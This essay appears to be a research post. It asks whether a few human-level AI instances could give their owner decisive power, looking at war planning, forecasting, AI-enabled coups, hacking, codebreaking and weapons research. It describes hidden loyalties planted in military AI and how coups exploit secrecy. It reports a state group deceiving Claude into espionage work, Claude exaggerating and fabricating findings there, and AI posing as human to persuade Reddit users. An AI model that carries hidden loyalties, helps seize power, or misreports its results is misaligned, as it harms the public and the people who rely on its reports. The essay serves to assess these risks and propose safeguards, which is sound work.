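The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, because enemies in war learn to be unpredictable. They adopt what game theory calls mixed strategies, choosing at random among several options so that no single counter-move always works.

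A small example (not Weisiger's) shows why cleverness doesn't help against this. An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can place its reserves in only one of them. The attack succeeds 80% of the time if the reserves are in the wrong place and 20% of the time if they are in the right one. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker's chance of success is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

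whichever side it chooses. A genius and a mediocre general do equally well. If the attacker can predict the position of the reserves with probability q, the chance of success becomes 20% + 60% × q. A spy who sees the reserves move makes q equal to 1 and raises the chance to 80%. Reasoning can raise q only if the defender's choice follows some pattern.

Real defenders do follow patterns, because they don't decide what to fortify at random. Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany led the Allies to expect the main attack through the Low Countries, then sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest. The deception worked, but if the French and British generals had noticed in time and turned their forces around, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger concludes that an AI might find the best plan available, but that the plan could still fail.

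The same campaign also shows how valuable one adviser can be. The plan came largely from one staff officer, Erich von Manstein, whose superiors had moved him to another post before Hitler heard of it and adopted it. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) points out that France had more tanks than Germany, many of them better armoured. The French spread theirs thinly among the infantry, while the Germans grouped theirs and worked out a new way of fighting with them. A few human-level instances might conceivably produce an idea as good as Manstein's. But Germany already had an enormous army to carry out his plan, and it still lost the war.

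Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots, since current systems solve hard problems but fail at basic ones. A motivated enemy would look for these failures and exploit them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers a possible example. In its simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways, but none of them ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no lives were at stake in the simulations. Still, a rival who knew that a government took advice from such a model could provoke that government into a fight it should have avoided. If the public can use a cheaper version of the model,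 rivals can search that version for weaknesses.

Many military problems don't have a clever solution. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and a prepared defender can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." An AI could find the route through it with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still suffer heavy losses. He also doesn't think any message, however well worded, would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If people suspected that an occupier's messages came from an AI, they might resist harder.

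Weisiger grants artificial general intelligence far more than human-level ability, so his argument applies more strongly to a few instances that are only as good as a skilled planner.

### Being better on average

One reply is that an adviser only has to make better decisions on average than the other side's advisers, not be unbeatable.

Stratego, a board game in which each player commands an army of pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, is a good test because bluffing and unpredictability matter so much. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU and Stanford built a program called Ataraxos, which played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it won 15, drew four and lost one. Ataraxos was beatable, as Weisiger would predict, but its one loss hardly affected the result. However, it had prepared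 by playing 163 million games against itself, under fixed rules. A general staff can't practise a war that many times, and a human-level adviser would not have as large a lead over a human opponent.

Much smaller advantages can also compound. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes 10% of their current money on each will typically multiply their money about 150 times over 1,000 bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million, almost 16 doublings, in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander believed him, but founders whose AIs lost money presumably talk about it less.

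Traders can profit from slightly better judgment because they make many bets, risk a small part of their money on each, and can decline any bet they don't like. A bid for world domination has none of these features. Suppose the AI's owner has to win five separate confrontations, one with each serious rival, and good advice raises the chance of winning each from 50% to 60%. The chance of winning all five rises from about 3% to 8%, and few leaders would risk their country at either probability.

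A slightly better adviser is most useful to an owner who has years of small decisions to make, such as which concession to demand, which ally to court or which official to appoint. Better decisions of this kind could well improve a state's bargaining position with other states. Some elected leaders have also dismantled democracies in roughly this way, through small decisions made over years.

### Forecasters, wargames and planning staffs in 2026

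There is now good evidence on how well AI predicts political events, which is a large part of an analyst's job. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was large:

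| Round | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten, so a few good forecasters did better than a large group of mixed quality.

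Other contests give similar results. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its ForecastBench test. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.)

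These are ordinary forecasts, such as whether a party will win an election. A planner needs conditional forecasts, such as how a rival would respond *if* the navy blockaded a port. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts whether AI can make conditional forecasts well first on its list of open challenges.

They are hard to check, because a government that orders the blockade never finds out what would have happened without it.

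The same problem makes strategy hard to teach. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said he expects skill at strategic planning to come later than skill at coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Ord similarly told 80,000 Hours that a company can't send a regulator 10,000 versions of an email to learn which one is convincing. The first system to match people at everything else might therefore still be a mediocre strategist.

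Start-ups now also sell forecasting ability, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. If an owner's instances only matched good human forecasters, its rivals could buy the same forecasting ability.

Evidence from military planning is thinner. The Pentagon's Thunderforge programme has put AI agents into the planning staffs of the US Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an item in the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. The same figure appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, sponsored material from a company that sells such agents. The testers were supposedly independent, but neither page names them or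 gives the number of teams. If the figure means that the work took 36% less time, 100 planners could do the work of about 156. That would help a busy headquarters, but faster planning is not evidence of better strategy.

Much of AI's benefit in wargames also comes from volume. Turn Zero's designer finds that AI can play a "decent (not perfect)" enemy, but values it most for running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, whereas a game with human players normally runs once or twice. A few instances couldn't play thousands of full games, but they could design the games and have cheaper software play them.

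A more direct test, the US Marine Corps' "Mindgame" tournament, began on December 1, 2026 and runs until April 2027. Military personnel and defence civilians play against an AI commander in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*).

### When the opponent is the owner's own government

A company that wanted to dominate the world would first have to deal with its own government, and so would a politician or general who wanted to rule without limits. In some ways, their own government would be much easier to overcome than a rival state, because it has few defences against the people who already run it and its nuclear weapons are useless against someone in its own capital.

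A coup also takes surprisingly little force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions. Three battalions might have 2,000 or 3,000 soldiers, which is less than 1% of an army the size of America's.

On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups can succeed. Soldiers mostly don't want to fight each other, so each tries to join the side that the others will join. The government therefore survives if everyone expects it to, even if most soldiers dislike it, and falls if everyone expects the coup to succeed. Plotters have to change what soldiers believe about other soldiers. They capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the commanders together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of the army can defeat the rest this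 way, provided the rest never discover that they agree with each other.

So a coup depends heavily on timing, persuasion and secrecy, and a small group of advisers can help with all three.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed treatment of how AI might change this. Part of their argument concerns exclusive access, a situation in which one small group can use an AI capability that nobody else has:

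1. AI will become better than top human experts at political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.
2. A few executives or officials may be able to use these abilities when nobody else can.
3. If everyone had them, different groups could keep each other in check. With exclusive access, they can't.
4. A coup needs only a small part of a country's forces, as long as the rest don't intervene.
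5. A small group with exclusive access could therefore take over a country, perhaps even an established democracy.

In support of the second premise, they expect rising costs, faster AI research and government centralisation to leave fewer leading projects. Each project's managers will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees. A chief executive could demand an exemption to be more productive, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Very expensive AI strengthens this premise, because a company that can run only seven instances has to decide who gets them.

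### Which routes need only a few instances

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an AI workforce of millions or even billions, and many of their scenarios depend on it. Others need very little AI labour:

| Route to power | Work for the AI | Are a few instances enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Political strategy | Advising on allies, timing and which checks to weaken first | Yes |
| Legal weaknesses | Finding gaps in constitutions and laws | Yes, since each gap needs finding only once |
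| A false impression of victory | Breaking into military communications | Perhaps, if there is a flaw to find |
| Secret loyalties | Planting a hidden loyalty in AI that the army will use | Perhaps for the planting, but the army must then run many instances |
| Surveillance and selective prosecution | Watching and investigating large numbers of people | No |
| Loyal replacements for soldiers and officials | Doing their jobs | No |
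| A secret private army | Designing weapons and running the factories | Only for some of the design |

Secret loyalties are unusual because the plotter doesn't pay for most of the AI. If a developer hides a loyalty in a model and the army then runs 100,000 copies of it, the army pays for them. But this can't happen while human-level AI is too expensive to deploy widely, unless cheaper, less capable models can control the weapons.

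A weakness in the law may be of little use without political power. In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel told friends that he had found a legal way for the United States to become a dictatorship, and nothing came of it. A legal argument works only if judges, officials and officers accept it, or if the leader is strong enough to ignore them.

The routes in the lower half of the table matter most after a coup. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many people refused to cooperate with it. A ruler with a huge AI workforce could replace the people who refused, but one with seven instances would still need tax collectors, engineers and police, and would have to keep them reasonably content.

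### What survives at human level

The first premise fails if the AI is only human-level. Presidents and chief executives can already hire excellent strategists, lawyers and pollsters, and so can their opponents. Adding a few AIs of the same quality changes little, as with any large staff.

Davidson was cautious even about what much stronger systems could do. Asked whether exclusive access to them would be enough for a head of state to carry out a coup, he said it was "a lot less clear" than with loyal AI spread throughout the army. He thought the leader would mostly use the AI's advice to get that loyal AI deployed. Skipping that step would probably take something like a superintelligence that could quickly design overwhelming new weapons and build them in automated factories.

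Persuasion is a possible exception, since AI may already be as good at it as the best people. Davidson recalled a University of Zurich study in which AI comments on a Reddit debate forum ranked at or near the top percentile for persuasiveness. The researchers had let the AI pose as human, against the forum's rules, and the study seemed unlikely to be published. Persuading a whole electorate one conversation at a time would take an enormous number of instances, but a plotter may need to win over only a few dozen officers. However, those officers know each other, and persuading them to commit treason as a stranger, even with a well-written argument, is quite different from persuading Reddit users.

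Secrecy remains an advantage of using AI instances. If a president asks a human strategist to help overturn an election, the strategist may refuse, resign or call a journalist. An instance trained to obey won't do any of these, so the plotter can explore plans that would be too dangerous to discuss with another person. The plotter would still need staff willing to train the instance to obey.

This helps most with gradual seizures of power, in which an elected leader removes one check after another. Davidson considers Venezuela the clearest completed case and Hungary a more recent example of the same tendency. Such a leader makes hundreds of small decisions over many years and can back out of most that go badly, much like the trader with a 55% success rate. A few discreet human-level AI advisers could plausibly change the outcome in a country where the contest was already close, but probably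 not in one with strong courts and an army loyal to the constitution.

A successful coup would not give a decisive strategic advantage either. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that a coup in the leading AI country could end with its leaders controlling the world, but this depends on AI progress so rapid that the country comes to dominate every other power. Without that, someone who seized power in Washington would command the same army and face the same nuclear-armed rivals as any other president.

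### Secret use and safeguards

Ord worries about AI companies secretly using their own models internally. Everyone might be able to use the same model, but only its owner could afford a million times the normal inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, often focus on models that companies release. A company's internal AI could therefore pass the human range of ability without anyone outside knowing. Rules based on training compute wouldn't catch this either, because a single use at a million times the normal inference can still take much less compute than the original training.

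Anthropic created a case of exclusive access when it restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. Some people who study coup risk worried that models like this reduce the number of conspirators needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. Others saw a useful precedent in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access so they could fix their own systems first. But this left one private company to decide who deserved protection. Other developers tend to catch up, so such a lead may not last long, and a plotter would have to act before they did.

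Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards:

- Developers should train AI to refuse to help with coups, and outside auditors should test it for secret loyalties.
- Companies should keep logs of internal use and have several people review them.
- Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Developers should share strategic abilities with the public where possible, and otherwise with legislators from several parties, auditors and the company's board.

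Sharing a model works less well as a remedy for exclusive access when the advantage comes from inference. Forethought acknowledges in an appendix that a few people could still have the best strategic advice if everyone had the model but not enough computing power to run it at its best. It suggests that AI research projects using a lot of compute should need approval from more people, and the same rule could cover strategic advice. Ord wants governments to require more transparency about what the best internal models can do. To catch a leader using seven very expensive AI advisers, an inspector would also need to know who was using the chips and what they were asking.

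## Cyber operations and codebreaking

A few expensive instances have better prospects in hacking and codebreaking than in planning. An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program, or in the mathematics behind a cipher, can use it against every system that has the flaw. Unlike war planners, attackers can also usually test their ideas, by installing the target's software on a spare computer and trying the attack there. Such testing makes it worth paying for many attempts, and it lets developers train models on this kind of work automatically.

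### Flaws, exploits and access

A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that lets someone do things its designers never intended. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that mistake. Access is what the attacker gains by using the exploit, such as the ability to read a ministry's email until someone detects the intrusion.

Attackers can reuse vulnerabilities and exploits, but they mostly can't reuse access. One exploit for a common operating system might work on a billion machines, but the attacker still has to get into each network separately, work out what is valuable there, and stay hidden, so this work grows with the number of targets. A handful of instances could plausibly find all the vulnerabilities needed for a very large operation, but do almost none of the work inside each network.

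### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In the weeks before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used the model to look for zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it, and another five million runs of the same tests would probably not have caught it either.

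Anthropic thinks that models like Mythos are better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which puts Mythos close to a top expert in this one field. Mythos was not especially expensive. Project Glasswing's participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with the $10 per million that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. Mythos was scarce only because Anthropic restricted access to it.

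To give defenders a head start, Anthropic shared Mythos with 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. At Mythos's prices, that buys 0.8 to 4 trillion tokens, or between 400 and 20,000 years of one person's work at GPT-5's rate of token use. Defenders need this much because they have to search all their code and fix what they find, while an attacker only has to find one flaw they missed.

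The exclusive access was short, and a company that wanted to exploit being the only owner of such a model would have had about one summer to do it. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on September 1 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models.

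### How success depends on the computing budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

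*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models and finds that each tenfold increase in tokens used at inference adds roughly the same amount of progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model.

Suppose Opus 4.6 had the full 59% gain, from about 10 steps to 16. If each further tenfold increase in tokens added another six steps, it would average 22 steps with a billion tokens and finish the network with about 100 billion. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 million. But Mythos averaged 22 steps with only 100 million tokens, so moving to a newer model improved results about as much as using ten times the inference. Even if the trend continues that far, which nobody has tested, an owner who spends 10,000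 times the usual amount may be only a few model generations ahead of everyone else.

In longer operations, AI agents use far more compute for each hour of human work they replace. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. At $10 per million tokens, replacing an hour of human work costs around $0.60 on the minute-long task, $10 on the hour-long task, and $250 on the week-long task. If the same trend held for an operation that takes a person a year, the cost would be around $5,000 an hour. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that only a few organisations could afford to use human-level AI for the hardest cyber operations.

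All these tests were easier than attacking a real, well-run network. AISI's simulation had no defenders watching it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, points out that the model also started inside the network, and calculates that a human expert would have done the job more cheaply and reliably. That seems plausible, since an attempt using 100 million tokens costs $2,500 to $12,500 at Mythos's prices, or $8,000 to $42,000 per success if three attempts in ten succeed. Twenty hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour costs $2,400.

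The sceptical case has weakened since then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes later tests in which Mythos became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Tokenfeed, and succeeded in three of ten against a simulated industrial control system, where it had previously failed.

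### A real campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into the networks of technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had told Claude it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

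The results were less impressive than the automation. The group went after about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for the long-term spying. Newer models may do better on much of this. However, an October 2026 advisory from the FBI and the NSA, the American codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, still described Chinese government-linked hackers as combining automated and hands-on work.

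The campaign ran many cheap instances of a model that anyone could buy, and at its busiest it sent several requests a second. The owner of a few expensive human-level instances would presumably also have plenty of cheaper models, and could use the expensive ones to find new exploits and the cheap ones to run the break-ins. An owner running its own model would also have no supplier watching it, whereas Anthropic caught this group because the group was using Anthropic's service.

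Even so, hackers may not be able to use all the access they get. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds, a network management program, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then spied on roughly 100 companies and nine American government agencies, less than 1% of the organisations they could have entered. A larger AI workforce would help with this only if they were short of staff, and they may instead have held back to avoid discovery.

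### Attacks on ciphers

Most hacking takes advantage of programming mistakes. A flaw in the mathematics of a cipher is rarer, and it is more valuable because every correct implementation of the cipher has it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such discoveries. The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message or wrote a piece of software). HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers, which could break the schemes now in use. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. A group of Mythos agents found, developed and checked a much better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are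 still impractical to attack.

The researcher who supervised the agents was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave them project management advice. Two agents found the key idea between them. The first gave up on it too early, and the second worked out how to use it. So a few instances were enough here, though a single instance might have failed.

The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After a researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new, it sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. That took about a week and a billion tokens of output. At GPT-5's rate of token use, a billion tokens is between six months and five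 years of one person's work, which is well within what a few human-equivalents could produce.

Neither discovery threatened anyone, because no one was using HAWK yet and the AES attack would require the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Checking the AES result also took two researchers nearly a month. An owner who hoped to break ciphers secretly would need people to do this checking, or would have to concentrate on attacks it can test by running them.

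### When the attack needs a data centre

RSA, an older encryption method still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. In February 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number with open-source software. This took about 2,700 core-years, the amount of computing 2,700 processor cores do in a year. One clever agent might have written the software, but even many such agents would still have needed the processors to run it.

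More chips wouldn't get an attacker much further without a new idea. For the best published method, the work needed to factor a number N is roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, or about 540,000 core-years, which is within reach of an organisation with a large data centre. The 2,048-bit numbers now in common use take about 200 billion times as much work as the 829-bit one. Even someone who owned all the world's chips would need better mathematics to factor them, and a few top-expert instances might find it.

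### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the American government, and on December 2 the NSA and two other offices said in a public statement that the weaknesses were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

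The companies have not published the methods or named the ciphers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects what outsiders have worked out. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the government's advice that the discovery might let ordinary computers attack common elliptic curves, which underlie much of the web's encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that someone had broken one of these curves, P-256, but cautioned that cryptographers call a cipher "broken" long before anyone can use the attack to read messages. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute.

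The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Both companies and Google paused, and the agency was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work, according to a Reuters story retold in Chinese in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026). In the same story, Soghoian objected that nobody can monopolise mathematical discoveries.

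He is probably right. Two competing companies found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, and Google reported similar progress to the government. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, but each would have been unwise to assume that only it had found them. One source told Reuters that Chinese models might be only 90 days behind.

The NSA may also have known already. It employs many mathematicians, and as Soghoian notes, the public knows almost nothing about its codebreaking successes since the Second World War. If it did know, the United States could secretly break widely used encryption, possibly for years, and still couldn't tell Russia or China what to do. This is speculation, but it is a reason to doubt that such a break would be decisive by itself.

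### From a broken cipher to useful intelligence

An attacker who can break a cipher still has to collect the encrypted messages, which takes cable taps, satellites or hacked equipment. Many systems also use a new key for every conversation. If recovering each key takes $1 million of computing, $1 billion pays for decrypting only a thousand conversations, and the attacker has to guess in advance which ones matter.

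An agency also has to read the messages it decrypts. Suppose it decrypts 10 million a day, averaging 500 tokens each. A cheap model could translate and sort them for about $50,000 a day at $10 per million tokens. If human-level instances cost 10,000 times as much per token, the same job would cost $500 million a day, so the agency would have to use cheaper models for nearly all the reading and pass only the most interesting messages to the human-level instances. This seems workable, and it would take far fewer people than Bletchley Park needed.

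A few codebreaking instances would be most useful to an agency that already has the staff and intercepted messages to exploit them. According to VandeHei, tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters. A company with the same codebreaking discovery would have no intercepted messages to use it on.

### The patching race

A secret flaw lasts only until somebody else finds and fixes it. If each flaw has a 5% chance of being fixed in any month, it lasts 20 months on average. An attack that depends on ten different flaws, one for each of ten systems, then has only about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of still working after six months. If the attacker has three interchangeable flaws for each system, the chance rises to 83%. A few instances that keep finding new flaws could maintain such a stockpile more cheaply than a large staff.

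The calculation assumes that flaws disappear independently. But defenders who run a new model over all their code may fix thousands in a few weeks, including many that an attacker was saving. They don't need the best model for this. AISI tried several leading models as defenders, and each found something worth fixing. One problem took five steps to exploit, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

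Finding flaws is also much faster than getting everyone to install the fixes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that they can't easily update. An attacker could do them great harm using publicly known flaws, but would gain little advantage over rivals who also know about those flaws.

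Encryption takes the longest to replace. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the American government has moved its deadline for adopting quantum-resistant methods from 2035 to 2030. Google aims for 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish by mid-2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing the vulnerable ones. However, Anthropic has become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the replacements, so another migration may be needed.

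New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA advisory warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. An owner who broke the old ciphers in 2027 could read years of a rival's stored messages. Old messages might identify spies or reveal a weapon's weak points, but they would be less useful for finding a submarine today.

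Hackers can spy on another country, disrupt its systems and destroy equipment, but controlling it also requires troops to occupy its territory. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine's forces and others relied on. Russia had a large army ready to exploit the attack, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

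### The strongest case for a decisive result

The best counterargument is that a secret break of widely used encryption would work against every rival that uses it, which is true of few other results a small group could find. If the break covered digital signatures, its owner could forge them as well as read messages. Computers use these signatures to check who wrote a software update, so the owner might be able to install its own software on a huge number of machines. It could prepare secretly for months and then act everywhere on the same day.

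An attacker would still have to avoid discovery while preparing. Security researchers noticed the malicious SolarWinds update after about nine months, even though the campaign was designed to be quiet. The attacker may also be unable to read the most important military communications, because armed forces can deliver secret keys by hand and avoid vulnerable public-key cryptography.

An attack on nuclear command would have the largest payoff, since it might stop a rival from using its second-strike forces for long enough for the attacker to destroy them. But a 60% success rate against an undefended network is much less useful for this than for theft, because a thief who fails at one company can try the next. If an attacker had to cut five independent command links at the same moment, with a 95% chance of cutting each one, it would still fail almost one time in four, and it would need to have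 its missiles ready before it knew the result.

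## Scientific and weapons research

A state that could destroy its rivals' forces outright would have no need to sabotage their command networks first. Perhaps a few excellent AI researchers could invent a weapon that makes this possible. For the invention to give their owner a decisive strategic advantage, four things have to be true:

1. Such a weapon is possible with today's materials and industry, and a few researchers could think of it.
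2. Nobody has built it yet because nobody has done the thinking.
3. The owner can quickly test it, manufacture it and train people to use it.
4. Rivals can't copy or counter it before the owner has used it.

Most published versions of this argument assume superintelligent researchers. It is much less obvious that human-level researchers would have an idea everyone else has missed.

### Is there an idea within reach?

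Pimpale expects that even an early superintelligence would first build weapons people have already imagined, because these are easier than unimagined ones. He means technology that would probably arrive within 20 to 50 years anyway. His precedent is the atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells described in a novel in 1914. Wells knew that radium gives off a huge amount of energy as it decays, but not how to release it all at once.

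If Pimpale is right, the owner of a few human-level instances would have difficulty using them to gain a decisive weapon. When everyone knows a weapon is possible and nobody has it, the missing part is usually something other than the idea. Building the atomic bomb that Wells imagined required the laboratory discovery of nuclear fission, in 1938, and then enormous factories. Rivals also tend to have people working on any weapon they can foresee.

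A weapon that nobody has foreseen would avoid this problem, but it is very hard to say how likely such a weapon is. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel (2026) writes that with ideas, "one never quite knows how hard they are to find until they're found."

Stealth aircraft are probably the best precedent for the optimistic view. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. Soviet authorities let him publish it because they saw no military value in it, and the US Air Force had it translated in 1971. A few years later, with one colleague's help, the Lockheed engineer Denys Overholser used it to write a program that predicted how an aircraft made of flat panels would look on radar. Lockheed used the program to design the F-117, which Iraqi radar could hardly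 detect in 1991.

The obstacle here was intellectual, and very few people were needed to overcome it. Someone also had to notice the importance of an obscure paper from another country, and an AI that has read every technical journal should be unusually good at that.

### How much AI labour the discoveries of 2026 took

The year's scientific results give a rough idea of how many instances a discovery needs. The best documented is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes around 10,000 agents that finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. That comes to about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents from other problems partway through.

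One of those problems, an easier one, was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours.

Anthropic's biggest discovery in biology falls between the two. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. In ordinary engineering, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes 16 agents that spent two weeks and about $20,000 writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run.

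| Result | Agents | Hours | Agent-hours | Working years | Time for ten agents working nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 | 880,000 | 440 | 10 years |
| Enzyme system | 950 | 21 | 20,000 | 10 | 12 weeks |
| Euler equations | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 3 weeks |
| C compiler | 16 | up to 336 | up to 5,400 | 2.7 | 3 weeks |

The last column assumes that ten agents could do the same work one piece after another. They might need less time than the column shows, because returns diminish when thousands of agents work on one problem. They might also never finish if the solution depended on thousands of different starting points.

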